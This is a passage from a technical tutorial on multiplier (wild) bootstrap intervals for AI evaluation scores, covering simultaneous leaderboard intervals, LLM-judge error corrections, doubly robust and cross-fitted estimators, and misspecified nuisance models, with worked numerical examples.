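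They also help with a leaderboard's multiple-comparisons problem. If ten models have independent errors and each gets a 95% interval, all ten intervals cover their targets in only about 60% of repeated samples. A simultaneous interval has to make the chance that all of them cover equal to 95%. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, do this for the effects of a policy on different groups in different years. Applied to a leaderboard, their procedure works as follows:

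1. In each draw, divide the absolute difference between each model's perturbed score and its original score by that model's standard error.
2. Record the largest of these ratios across the models.
3. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima over all draws, and call it c.
4. Give every model the interval $\hat\theta_j \pm c$ standard errors.

For ten models, c ranges from 1.96, if their errors are perfectly correlated, to about 2.80, if they are independent. Dividing by the standard error in step 1 gives more precise scores narrower intervals. Callaway and Sant'Anna note that the procedure is still valid without this division, but all intervals then have the same width and may be wider than necessary. The package *DoubleML* (2021) offers the studentized version, which includes the division.

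The standard Bonferroni and Šidák corrections don't account for the correlation between models' scores. Models on a shared benchmark tend to fail the same questions, so these corrections are too conservative. In their 2022 review, Chernozhukov and colleagues work out the extreme case of perfectly correlated scores. With 100 such scores, a Šidák test with a nominal error rate of 5% would reject a true hypothesis only about 0.05% of the time. The bootstrap accounts for the correlation because each draw reproduces it from the data.

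The theory even allows more scores than observations. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, proved that normal multipliers give the right distribution in the limit for the maximum of p averages, whatever the correlation between them. For bounded observations, the condition is that $(\log p)^7/n$ shrinks toward zero at a polynomial rate. With 100 models and 1,000 questions, this ratio is about 44, so the theorem does not guarantee accuracy at that size. In one simulated example with heavy-tailed errors, the normal approximation behind the theorem was still close, particularly in the tail that determines c.

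### Which multipliers to draw

The variance formula holds for any independent multipliers with variance one, so the choice of multiplier affects only the shape of the distribution of the draws. The table compares four common multipliers, all with mean zero. The last column applies the interquartile rule to a safety test with one failure in 1,000 prompts. For that test, the standard deviation of the draws is 0.10 percentage points with all four multipliers.

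| Multiplier | Values | Third moment | Interquartile standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rademacher | −1 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian | Standard normal | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mammen | −0.618 (probability 0.724) or 1.618 (probability 0.276) | 1 | 0.16 |
| Exponential, minus one | Any number above −1 | 2 | 0.08 |

The third moment of the multipliers, the average of ξ³, determines how much of the influence values' skewness the draws retain. Rademacher and Gaussian multipliers make the draws symmetric, Mammen's reproduce the skewness, and exponential multipliers double it. Skewness matters if the evaluator takes the interval from the quantiles of the draws, but much less if the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) still uses Mammen's weights in Callaway and Sant'Anna's procedure.

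In the safety test, the single failure has an influence value of 0.999 and every other prompt has one of −0.001. The failure dominates the sum, so the draws take on the shape of its multiplier's distribution, and dividing their interquartile range by 1.349 is right only if that shape is normal. A similar effect may explain a result from Matsouaka and colleagues. In their main simulation with correct models, Rademacher and exponential multipliers gave almost the same median standard error for the effect on treated people, 0.92 and 0.91, against a true value of 0.93. For the effect on untreated people with a wrong outcome model, they gave 3.19 and 2.80, against a true value of 3.80. The two multipliers give the same standard deviation apart from simulation noise, so most of the gap between 3.19 and 2.80 must come from using the interquartile range. Using the standard deviation instead would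 remove this dependence on the multiplier, but the estimate would still fall short of 3.80.

Matsouaka and colleagues draw exponential multipliers with mean one instead of subtracting one first. The perturbation then has an extra term:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\hat\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\xi_i - 1)\hat\varphi_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\varphi_i.$$

The last term is zero if the influence values average exactly zero, as they do for a mean or for least squares. Otherwise it shifts every draw by the same amount, which moves the quantiles but leaves the standard deviation and the interquartile range unchanged. Subtracting one from each multiplier reduces the shift to zero on average.

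Centring the influence values is also sensible. *Semiparametric Inference for Functional Difference-in-Differences* (2026) subtracts their mean for numerical convenience, even though it is algebraically zero in that setting. Without any centring, the standard error can be too large. For example, random signs applied to the raw scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 give a standard error of 0.433, twice the correct figure.

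Multipliers with a mean of one suit a weighted refit bootstrap, where they weight the observations and should sum to about n. *Doubly Robust Uniform Confidence Bands for Group-Time Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (2023) uses such weights and refits a local regression for each draw. It calls this procedure multiplier bootstrapping, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone whether anything was refitted.

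### One multiplier per cluster

Independent multipliers treat the observations as independent. When questions share a passage, or several audit sessions share a scenario, the evaluator should draw one multiplier per cluster and apply it to every observation in the cluster. The variance of the perturbed score is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s}\Big(\sum_{i \in s}\hat\varphi_i\Big)^2,$$

where s runs over the clusters. This is a clustered version of the plug-in variance. If the second model's two correct answers concern one passage and its two wrong answers another, the clusters' influence values sum to 1 and −1. The standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.354.

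Two clusters are far too few except as an illustration. Callaway and Sant'Anna say the clustered procedure is reliable only with many clusters. Their application uses county employment data, and they suggest one multiplier per state if counties in a state share shocks. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of random signs, half of them mirror images of the other half, so the extreme quantiles are very coarse. Gaussian multipliers would smooth the distribution, but five cluster totals would still be too few to estimate a variance well.

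### Cost and stability compared with refitting

Each draw of the wild bootstrap takes one multiplication and one addition per observation for each score. According to Li and colleagues, refitting a treatment model with p predictors and N observations takes on the order of Np² operations per replicate. The wild bootstrap saves time by skipping this refit, but other methods can skip it too. *Empirical Likelihood for Nonsmooth Functionals* (2026) resamples already computed contributions with replacement, without refitting the nuisance models. For a single score, the plug-in formula takes less computation than either method.

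Refitting can also fail outright. If a calibration set of 200 answers contains only three incorrect ones, a resample of 200 misses all three with probability (1 − 3/200)²⁰⁰, or about 5%. In roughly 100 of 2,000 resamples, the evaluator would have no incorrect answers to estimate the judge's specificity from. Matsouaka and colleagues describe the same problem in medical data, where a resample may contain very few people from one treatment group and the refitted model then produces extreme weights. The wild bootstrap avoids this problem because it keeps every observation in every draw.

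That stability can hide a shortage of data. If the judge happens to reject all three incorrect answers, its estimated specificity is 100%, and the influence values that describe the error in this estimate are all zero. The wild bootstrap then treats the specificity as certain without warning, whereas the failed resamples would at least have shown that the data were thin.

### A safety test with no failures

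The same thing can happen to the score itself. If a model passes every prompt in a safety test, the estimated failure rate is zero and each influence value is 0 − 0 = 0. Every perturbed rate is then zero whatever the multipliers, so the interval shrinks to a point, as the textbook interval does. Using more draws or another multiplier distribution does not widen it. The ordinary bootstrap also gives a single point, because every resample contains only passes.

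A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent prompts in a row. When it does, the bootstrap interval is the single point zero and excludes the true rate, so the interval's coverage cannot exceed 63%. An exact binomial bound avoids this problem. It is the largest failure rate p that would leave at least a 5% chance of n straight passes, found by solving $(1 - p)^n = 0.05$. The bound is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts, as mentioned earlier, and 5.8% for 50.

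With one failure in 1,000, the usual interval has some width but is still inaccurate. It runs from −0.10% to 0.30%, while an exact 95% binomial interval extends up to 0.56%. In a table of several models, a zero standard error also breaks the simultaneous procedure, because the ratio for that model is zero divided by zero. The evaluator has to leave that model out of the maximum and give it a binomial bound. For all the intervals to be correct at once, the evaluator also has to split the 5% error rate between the two methods.

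## When the interval includes the fitted model's own error

If the influence values leave out a source of error, the bootstrap multipliers cannot account for it. The evaluator can either add a term for the fitted correction's error to the influence function or use an estimator that, to first order, is unaffected by small errors in the fitted model.

### The term for the fitted model

Write θ for the target and η for the nuisance parameters, such as a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Many estimators choose $\hat\theta$ so that an equation holds on average over the data:

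$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(W_i;\hat\theta,\hat\eta) = 0.$$

For a plain mean, m is W − θ and there is no η. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, expand this equation around the true values of θ and η. Let A be the expected change in m per unit change in θ, and B the expected change per unit change in η. Solving for the error in the estimate gives

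$$\hat\theta - \theta \approx -A^{-1}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(W_i;\theta,\eta) + B(\hat\eta - \eta)\Big].$$

With η known, only the sum would remain. But $\hat\eta$ is an estimate too, and its error is approximately the average of its own influence function, ψ. Substituting that average gives the full influence function of the score:

$$\varphi(W) = d(W) + S\,\psi(W), \qquad d = -A^{-1}m, \quad S = -A^{-1}B.$$

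The direct term d is the influence an observation would have if η were known. The sensitivity S is how much the score changes per unit error in $\hat\eta$. The evaluator can find S by changing $\hat\eta$ slightly and recomputing the score.

To compute ψ, the evaluator needs to know how the nuisance model was fitted. If $\hat\eta$ is the value of $\eta$ that makes the average of $g(W_i;\eta)$ zero, the influence value of observation i on $\hat\eta$ is $-\hat G^{-1}g(W_i;\hat\eta)$, where $\hat G$ is the average derivative of g with respect to $\eta$. This formula covers most models with a fixed number of parameters fitted by maximum likelihood, including Bradley–Terry ratings.

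The variance of the full influence function is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varphi) = \operatorname{Var}(d) + \operatorname{Var}(S\psi) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(d, S\psi).$$

An interval that treats the fitted model as known includes only Var(d). If the evaluator fitted the model on separate data, the covariance is zero and the interval is too narrow. If the evaluator used the same data to fit the model and compute the estimate, the covariance can be negative and outweigh the added variance, in which case the interval is too wide.

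Solving the equations for θ and η together gives the sandwich variance, which equals the plug-in variance of the full influence values. For a single score, the wild bootstrap therefore reproduces a closed-form answer in this case too.

### The judge correction with both samples

Suppose the developer from the opening example switches to a better judge. It passes 700 of the 1,000 test answers. On the calibration set it passes 90 of 100 correct answers and rejects 80 of 100 incorrect ones. Write p for the pass rate, $q_1$ for the sensitivity and $q_0$ for the specificity. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is

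$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1 - \hat q_0)} = \frac{0.70 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = \frac{0.5}{0.7} = 0.714.$$

Differentiating this formula gives the sensitivities. With J for the denominator, they are

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial p} = \frac{1}{J} = 1.43, \qquad \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial q_0} = \frac{1-\theta}{J} = 0.41, \qquad \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial q_1} = -\frac{\theta}{J} = -1.02.$$

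If the estimated sensitivity of the judge is one point too high, the corrected accuracy is about one point too low. The standard errors of the pass rate, specificity and sensitivity are 1.4, 4.0 and 3.0 points. Multiplying each by the size of the derivative of the corrected accuracy with respect to that estimate gives contributions of 2.1, 1.6 and 3.1 points. The three estimates come from different answers, so the squares of these contributions add, and the standard error of the corrected accuracy is 4.0 points, or 0.040. The variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives the same figure.

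If we treat $q_0$ and $q_1$ as known, the standard error is 0.021 because it includes only the error from the pass rate. The nominal 95% interval then runs from 67.4% to 75.5% instead of from 63.5% to 79.3%. It extends only about one true standard error on each side of the estimate, so it contains the true accuracy in about 68% of repeated samples.

The wild bootstrap needs this result broken down into an influence value for each answer. With a verdict of 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, a test answer's value is 1.43 × (verdict − 0.70). A calibration answer's value is −1.02 × (verdict − 0.90) if the answer is known to be correct, and 0.41 × ((1 − verdict) − 0.80) if it is known to be incorrect.

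| Answers | Judge's verdict | Number | Influence value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Pass | 700 | 0.429 | 8% |
| Test | Reject | 300 | −1.000 | 18% |
| Calibration, correct | Pass | 90 | −0.102 | 6% |
| Calibration, correct | Reject | 10 | 0.918 | 52% |
| Calibration, incorrect | Reject | 80 | 0.082 | 3% |
| Calibration, incorrect | Pass | 20 | −0.327 | 13% |

Each of the 1,200 answers gets its own multiplier, and the perturbed score is

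$$\hat\theta^* = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{\text{test}}\xi_i\hat\varphi_i + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{\text{correct}}\xi_j\hat\varphi_j + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{\text{incorrect}}\xi_k\hat\varphi_k.$$

Each group contributes the sum of its squared influence values, divided by the square of its size, to the variance of the draws. The contributions are 0.00043 for the test answers, 0.00094 for the correct calibration answers and 0.00027 for the incorrect ones. They total 0.00163, so the standard deviation of the draws is 0.040. If the developer leaves out the two calibration sums, it falls to 0.021.

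Averaging all 1,200 values together without rescaling them would give a standard error of 0.017, which is even smaller than the standard error that ignores the calibration error. To use a single average, the developer first has to multiply the test values by 1.2 and the calibration values by 12.

More than half of the variance comes from the ten correct answers that the judge rejected. Each has a multiplied value of about 0.9, and the average covers only 100 items. If seven of their random signs are positive and three are negative, these ten answers alone raise the perturbed score by 3.7 points. The estimated sensitivity, and therefore the interval, depends heavily on how many such rejections the calibration set contains.

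Having the judge grade an unlimited number of test answers would reduce the standard error only to 0.035, whereas doubling both calibration groups would reduce it to 0.032. Reallocating the existing 200 labels, with about 130 for correct answers and 70 for incorrect ones, would reduce it by only about 0.001.

Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples. They add one success and one failure to each calibration group, make a similar adjustment to the test set and shift the centre slightly. For these data the interval becomes 63.9% to 80.3%. The adjustment matters more when the judge makes no mistakes in a small calibration group, because multipliers alone would then produce no spread.

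Published trials of the correction have tested intervals that include the calibration error, but a reader can't tell from a ± sign whether a given interval includes it. Fiedler recommends that evaluators state which sources of error an interval covers (test sampling, calibration sampling, repeated judge runs or some combination) and report the judge's estimated error rates with their own intervals.

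### A test that becomes too cautious

The judge correction uses separate samples, so leaving out the fitting error makes its interval too narrow. A goodness-of-fit test fits and checks a model on the same data, and leaving out the fitting error there can have the opposite effect.

*Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (Huang and Niu, 2025) tests whether any member of a family of models could have produced the data. It focuses on models such as energy-based models, where the probability of an observation involves a normalizing constant that takes too much computation to evaluate. The kernelized Stein discrepancy avoids the constant by using only the gradient of the log density with respect to the data. The analyst uses this gradient to compute a feature vector $f_i$ for each observation, and the expected value of $f_i$ is zero if the model is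 right. The test statistic is the squared length of the average feature vector.

An ordinary wild bootstrap multiplies the $f_i$ by random multipliers to see how long their average would be by chance. Huang and Niu first adjust each vector for the fitted parameters:

$$\hat\Psi_i = f_i + \hat D\,\hat\psi_i.$$

Here $\hat\psi_i$ is the influence value of observation i on the fitted parameters, and $\hat D$ is the average change in the features per unit change in those parameters. As before, the sum consists of a direct term and a sensitivity times an influence value. The analyst fits the model once, computes the $\hat\Psi_i$ and applies centred multipliers to them. Huang and Niu prove that the test has the correct error rate in large samples if the average squared error of the estimated $\hat\psi_i$ shrinks to zero.

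One experiment tested samples of 100 observations for normality, with the mean and variance estimated from the same data. The samples were normal, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected 5% of them. In three batches of 300 datasets, the adjusted test rejected between 4.7% and 7.0%, within the range expected from simulation noise. The unadjusted test rejected only 0.7% to 1.0%.

The unadjusted test was too cautious because fitting pulls the model toward the data. Suppose an analyst tests whether the average deviation from the fitted mean is zero. It is always zero because the fitted mean is the sample average. Multiplying the deviations by random numbers would still produce a spread of averages, as if the analyst had known the mean in advance. In the full influence function, the direct term X − μ and the fitting term −(X − μ) cancel, so the spread is correctly zero.

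Being this conservative makes the test much less able to detect wrong models. When the data came from a mixture of two normal distributions centred at −1.25 and 1.25, the adjusted test detected the departure in 52% of datasets and the unadjusted one in 9%. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (2021) finds that a related test is also conservative. The omitted error always lowers that test's statistic, so a wild bootstrap that ignores the error still keeps false rejections below the nominal rate.

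Omitting the adjustment does not always matter much. For a model family with one fitted coefficient, Huang and Niu's unadjusted test rejected 3.2%, 6.4% and 5.0% of correct models in one, two and three dimensions, close to the adjusted test's 5.2%, 6.2% and 5.0%. The adjustment is also justified only for large samples. With 300 observations, the adjusted test rejected just 1.7% of correct models for a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with 30 visible and six hidden units.

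The comparison method was the bootstrap from *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, which resamples the data and refits the model each time. It was roughly 11 to 65 times slower in these experiments and wasn't consistently more accurate. In the two- and three-dimensional versions of the single-coefficient family, it rejected about 12% of correct models.

### Estimators with zero sensitivity

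An evaluator can avoid computing Sψ by choosing an estimator for which S is zero. This property, called Neyman orthogonality, means that a small change in η from its true value, in any direction, leaves the expected value of m unchanged to first order. The full influence function is then equal to the direct term.

The judge's verdicts in the opening example can show how this works. The calibration set there contained 200 answers, and suppose that the developer drew them at random from all 1,200. The judge passed 120 of them, of which 90 were correct, and rejected 80, of which 10 were correct. A simple calibration map $\hat\mu$ therefore predicts a 75% chance of correctness after a pass and 12.5% after a rejection. Let $R_i$ be 1 if answer i has a human label $Y_i$ and 0 otherwise, and let π be the chance of being labelled, here one in six. The estimator is

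$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\pi}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $X_i$ is the judge's verdict and N is 1,200. The first term averages the map's predictions over all the answers. The second adds the average amount by which the human labels exceed the predictions.

Suppose the map gave 80% instead of 75% after a pass. The average prediction would rise by three points, since the judge passes 60% of answers. But the residual of each passed calibration answer would fall by five points, lowering the average residual by three points. These changes cancel exactly here because the judge's pass rate is the same in the calibration set as overall. In a typical sample, the two pass rates would differ by about three points, and the error in the map would move the score by less than 0.2 points.

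Chen and colleagues derive this estimator's influence function and show that no other estimator has a smaller variance when the calibration answers are a random sample and nothing more is known about the judge. In the opening example, its standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the basic form of prediction-powered inference and 5.2 for Rogan–Gladen. The basic form uses the judge's verdict directly as its prediction of the human label, whereas $\hat\mu$ estimates how well the verdict predicts that label.

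The residual term is closely related to the term Sψ. An estimator that only averages the predictions of this two-valued map has a direct term of μ(X) − θ and a fitting term of (R/π)(Y − μ(X)). The orthogonal estimator includes that fitting term in its score, so the evaluator doesn't have to derive it separately. The two estimators give the same number here because the residuals average to zero in each verdict group, but they differ when the map is smoother or comes from a machine-learning method.

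Orthogonality does not help if the calibration answers come from a different mix than the test answers. In the example with the better judge, half of the calibration answers are correct but about 71% of the test answers are. If the developer treated the calibration set as a random sample, the orthogonal estimator would give 59%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows for such a difference, but its interval then needs the added term.

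The chance that an answer has a label often varies between answers, for example because people check long ones more often. The evaluator then has to model this chance too, so π becomes a second fitted function, $\hat\pi(X)$. The result is a doubly robust estimator, which is consistent if either the prediction model or the labelling model is correct. *Demystified* (Lok, 2024) uses this property to show that the sensitivity is zero. If the labelling model is held at its true value, the expected value of m stays at zero as the prediction model varies, so its derivative with respect to the prediction model is zero. The same argument with the roles reversed covers the labelling model.

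The remaining error is roughly the product of the two models' errors, and it must shrink faster than the sampling error, which shrinks at the rate 1/√n. A common sufficient condition is that each model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so quadrupling the data must reduce each by more than a factor of 1.4, while the sampling error halves. Lok allows errors that shrink at exactly $n^{-1/4}$, but their product could then be as large as the sampling error, so the stricter condition in Ahrens and colleagues is safer. The argument also assumes that both models approach the truth. *Why Is the Double-Robust Estimator for Causal Inference* (2025) explains that if one model is wrong, the score can still be consistent, but a variance estimate based on the direct term alone may not be.

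Orthogonality can also change what a method measures. Huang and Niu describe an orthogonal version of their Stein test that removes the part of each feature that responds to the fitted parameters, so a wild bootstrap works without influence values for those parameters. But if a wrong model differs from the family only in that part, the test cannot detect it. Removing that part also requires averages under the fitted model, which may have to come from simulation.

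### The same weight at every stage

An evaluator who does not want to derive an influence function can use the weighted refit bootstrap, which gives each observation a random weight and refits everything. In an estimator with several stages, the same observation may help to fit the nuisance model and then enter the final average. Yen-Chi Chen states in a June 2026 note that each observation must keep the same weight through every stage.

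Chen's example has 1,000 people, a predictor X distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and an outcome Y equal to 3 + 4X plus standard normal noise. People with high X are more likely to have a missing outcome, and about 28% of outcomes are observed on average. Regression adjustment fits a line to the complete cases, fills in each missing outcome from the line and averages all 1,000 values. Chen repeats this 500 times with random exponential weights of mean one, then compares the spread of the 500 estimates with the spread of estimates from 1,000 fresh datasets. The bootstrap recovers the true error when the regression and the final average use the same weights, but understates it when the weights are drawn separately for each stage.

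The influence function explains the difference. To first order, a refit with shared weights $V_i$ changes the estimate by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(V_i - 1)\big(\hat d_i + \hat S\hat\psi_i\big),$$

which is a wild bootstrap of the full influence values with the multiplier $V_i - 1$. If the regression has its own weights $V_i'$, the change is instead

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(V_i - 1)\hat d_i + (V_i' - 1)\hat S\hat\psi_i\big].$$

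The variance of each term is still right, but the covariance between the terms is lost. In regression adjustment that covariance is positive, because a person with an unusually high outcome raises the final average directly and also raises the fitted line that fills in the missing values.

Chen repeats the comparison for a doubly robust estimator with a linear outcome model and a logistic model for missingness. Both models are correct, so shared and separate weights are both valid in large samples. The influence functions for Chen's design imply the following large-sample standard errors.

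| Procedure | Regression adjustment | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| True standard error | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Refit with shared weights | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Refit with separate weights | 0.064 | 0.074 |
| Wild bootstrap, full influence values | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Wild bootstrap, fitted models treated as known | 0.040 | 0.074 |

For regression adjustment, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true mean about 91% of the time with separate weights and 71% of the time with the fitted line treated as known. The doubly robust estimator gives the right answer in every row because its sensitivity to both models is zero. Orthogonality sacrifices almost no precision in this design, since the two estimators' true standard errors differ by less than 1%. Chen still recommends shared weights for the doubly robust estimator because they track its actual error better in finite samples.

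Chen gives the same advice for inverse probability weighting, which divides each observed outcome by its estimated chance of being observed. Separate weights are wrong there too, but they can overstate the error. Suppose people label a random half of a chatbot's answers, and half of the answers are correct. If the labelling rate is estimated from the data, inverse probability weighting estimates accuracy as the share of labelled answers that are correct. When many answers happen to be labelled, the count of correct labelled answers and the estimated labelling rate both rise, and the effect cancels in their ratio. With separate weights, the two vary independently, so the effect doesn't cancel and the standard error is 41% too large.

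### Cross-fitting for flexible models

The examples so far have used nuisance models with a few parameters. An evaluator might instead use a random forest or a neural network to predict human labels from the judge's score, the answer's length and its topic. Ahrens and colleagues describe two problems with such models. Flexible methods reduce variance by allowing some bias, for example by shrinking predictions toward the average, and this *regularization bias* can carry over into the score. They can also fit the noise in their training observations, which causes *overfitting bias* if the same observations enter the final average.

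Orthogonality reduces regularization bias but does not deal with overfitting. In the extreme case, a calibration map memorizes all 200 human labels. Every residual $Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)$ is then zero, so the estimator makes no correction and the influence values do not reflect the map's errors. If the map's errors on new answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval leaves out a standard error of 0.4/√200, or 2.8 points.

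Cross-fitting solves this by computing each answer's prediction from a model that never saw that answer. For the 1,200 answers in the opening example, it could work as follows:

1. Split the answers at random into five folds of 240, each with about 40 labelled answers.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the map on the roughly 160 labelled answers in the other four.
3. Use this map to compute the orthogonal estimator's terms for the 240 answers in the fold set aside.
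4. Repeat for each fold, then average all 1,200 terms to get the score.
5. Subtract the score from each term to get the influence values, and apply the multipliers to these.

The evaluator fits the map five times, however many bootstrap draws follow. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) set out this combination of orthogonal estimators and cross-fitting, which economists now use widely. If the developer did not tune an off-the-shelf judge's prompt on the calibration answers, only the map fitted to the judge's scores needs cross-fitting.

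Cross-fitting needs to be combined with orthogonality. A map that shrinks all its predictions toward 50% does so for new answers too, so an estimator that only averages the predictions keeps that bias. An orthogonal estimator includes a residual term that removes it.

A different random split also gives slightly different maps and a slightly different score. The bootstrap does not capture this variation because it keeps the folds fixed. An evaluator can estimate its size by repeating the analysis with several splits.

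A more serious problem is that a flexible model's error may shrink too slowly as the sample grows. Ahrens and colleagues note that the guarantees for random forests and neural networks depend on strong assumptions or special tuning, and often do not apply to software with default settings. When the function has many inputs and no simplifying structure, no known method reaches the $n^{-1/4}$ rate. In an application to an online labour market, they also found that different reasonable learning methods could lead to substantively different conclusions.

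Evaluators who choose the calibration answers at random have an advantage over economists here, because they know each answer's chance of being labelled. One of the two errors in the product is therefore zero, and so is the product. The map can then learn slowly, or even poorly, without biasing the score, though a poor map does make the interval wider.

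## What theory says when a fitted model is wrong

The guarantees for orthogonal estimators assume that the fitted models approach the truth as the data grow. A misspecified model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, never does, because its assumed form cannot match the truth. How much this matters depends on which model is wrong and what a reader expects the interval to cover.

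### What "valid" can mean

Suppose a chatbot answers 2,000 questions, 60% of them correctly. The judge wrongly passes 25% of all answers and wrongly rejects 5%, so it passes 80% in total. An interval computed from the verdicts alone runs from about 78% to 82%.

As in the opening example, this interval covers the judge's long-run pass rate but not the chatbot's accuracy. It is therefore valid only if "valid" means covering the value the estimate converges to as data accumulate, rather than the intended target. The standard error of 0.9 points is right in the narrower sense that it matches how much the pass rate would vary over fresh samples.

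Armstrong (2025, *Misspecification in Econometrics*) uses the term "pseudo-parameter" for the value that a wrong model's estimate converges to. Armstrong also counts a model as misspecified if it describes the data perfectly but its parameter is not the quantity of interest. The judge's pass rate is misspecified in this second sense, even though the binomial formula is correct. On a leaderboard, the Bradley–Terry formula may itself be wrong. The fitted ratings then converge to the ratings that best fit the votes, and these can change even if the site changes only how often it compares each pair of models.

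The general theory of the wild bootstrap is about pseudo-parameters, the values at which the terms of the estimating equations average zero. Kline and Santos (2010) prove in *A Score Based Approach to Wild Bootstrap Inference* that tests based on perturbing these equations have the right error rate in large samples, even under misspecification. The proof requires the estimator to converge to a pseudo-parameter, which need not be the value the analyst wanted.

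Statisticians have had the same argument about the sandwich variance, which the wild bootstrap reproduces for a single score. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012) argues that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and a robust formula is unlikely to help much. In *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, King and Roberts (2015) argue that when the robust and ordinary standard errors differ a lot, it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that the misspecification has biased nothing else. Their argument is a good reason to treat a large difference as a warning about the estimate too.

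### Two models and four combinations

The doubly robust estimator averages the predictions $\hat\mu(X)$ over all the answers and adds the average weighted residual, $R\,(Y - \hat\mu(X))/\hat\pi(X)$. Here X is what the evaluator knows about every answer, such as the judge's score, R marks the labelled answers and $\hat\pi$ is the fitted labelling model. Write π and μ for the true functions, and $\bar\pi$ and $\bar\mu$ for the functions to which the fitted models converge. If the choice of which answers to label depends only on X, the estimate converges to the target plus

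$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(X)}{\bar\pi(X)} - 1\right)\big(\mu(X) - \bar\mu(X)\big)\right].$$

The first factor is zero everywhere if the labelling model is right, and the second is zero everywhere if the prediction model is right, so there is no bias if either model is right.

The 2,000 answers illustrate how a wrong model affects the standard error. Of the answers that the judge passes, 68.75% are correct, and of those it rejects, 25% are correct. Suppose people label a quarter of the rejected answers and one in 16 of the passed ones, or about 100 of each. A correct labelling model uses these two rates, and a wrong one assumes a rate of 10% for every answer. A correct prediction model uses the percentages of passed and rejected answers that are correct. A wrong one treats every verdict as correct, so it predicts 100% after a pass and 0% after a rejection. The influence functions give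 the large-sample results, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Labelling model | Prediction model | Estimate converges to | Plug-in standard error | True standard error | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 60% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 95% |
| Correct, rates fitted | Wrong | 60% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 98% |
| Correct, rates known and used | Wrong | 60% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 95% |
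| Wrong | Correct | 60% | 3.2 | 3.8 | 90% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 77% | 3.7 | 3.7 | Below 1% |

When both models are correct, the estimate has zero sensitivity to each of them, so the plug-in variance is right.

When only the labelling model is correct, errors in the prediction model still have no first-order effect, because the weights R/π average one at every X. But the residuals $Y - \bar\mu(X)$ no longer average zero, so the estimate is now sensitive to the labelling rates. Lok (2021), in *How estimating nuisance parameters can reduce the variance (with consistent variance estimation)*, works out what follows if the evaluator fits those rates by maximum likelihood. Regress each observation's direct term d on its contribution to the derivative of the labelling model's log-likelihood. The full influence value is the residual from this regression, so

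$$\operatorname{Var}(\varphi) = \operatorname{Var}(d) - \operatorname{Var}(\text{fitted part of } d).$$

A residual cannot vary more than the quantity it came from, so the plug-in variance, which uses Var(d), is conservative unless the fitted part is zero. If the evaluator knows the true rates and uses them, there is no fitting term and the plug-in variance is exact, but the true standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 3.8 when the rates are estimated. Estimating the rates makes the score more precise even when the evaluator already knows them, a result that Lok calls counterintuitive.

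When only the prediction model is correct, the roles reverse. Errors in the labelling rates have no first-order effect, but errors in the prediction model do, because the wrong weights no longer average one at every X. The plug-in variance omits the error from fitting the prediction model. With one fitted percentage per verdict, the missing term is

$$R\,\big(Y - \mu(X)\big)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(X)} - \frac{1}{\bar\pi}\right).$$

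The wrong labelling model gives every label a weight of 10. Adding the missing term corrects the weights to 16 for passed answers and 4 for rejected ones. This raises the standard error from 3.2 to 3.8 points here, but it could lower it for another judge, and no general rule predicts which will happen. Suppose a judge passes half of the answers, and 95% of its passes and 50% of its rejections are correct. If people label 5% of the passes and 15% of the rejections, the plug-in standard error is again 3.2 points, while the true one is 2.6.

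With only two verdicts, the three combinations with fitted rates and at least one correct model all give the same estimate, which is the average share of correct labels across the verdict groups, weighted by group size. Its true standard error is therefore 3.8 points in all three cases. But the plug-in formula gives 3.8, 4.5 or 3.2 points depending on which model, if any, is wrong, even though the wrong model has no effect on the estimate.

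When both models are wrong, the estimate converges to 77%. The correction should lower the judge's 80% by 20 points but lowers it by only three, because it gives too little weight to answers the judge wrongly passed and too much to those it wrongly rejected. The errors of two wrong models can cancel by chance, if their product is positive for some answers and negative for others, but this is not guaranteed. *Higher order influence functions and minimax estimation of nonlinear functionals* (2008) proves that, for a broad class of targets, the estimating function is unbiased if only one of the two functions is wrong, but not if both are.

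### Repairing the variance

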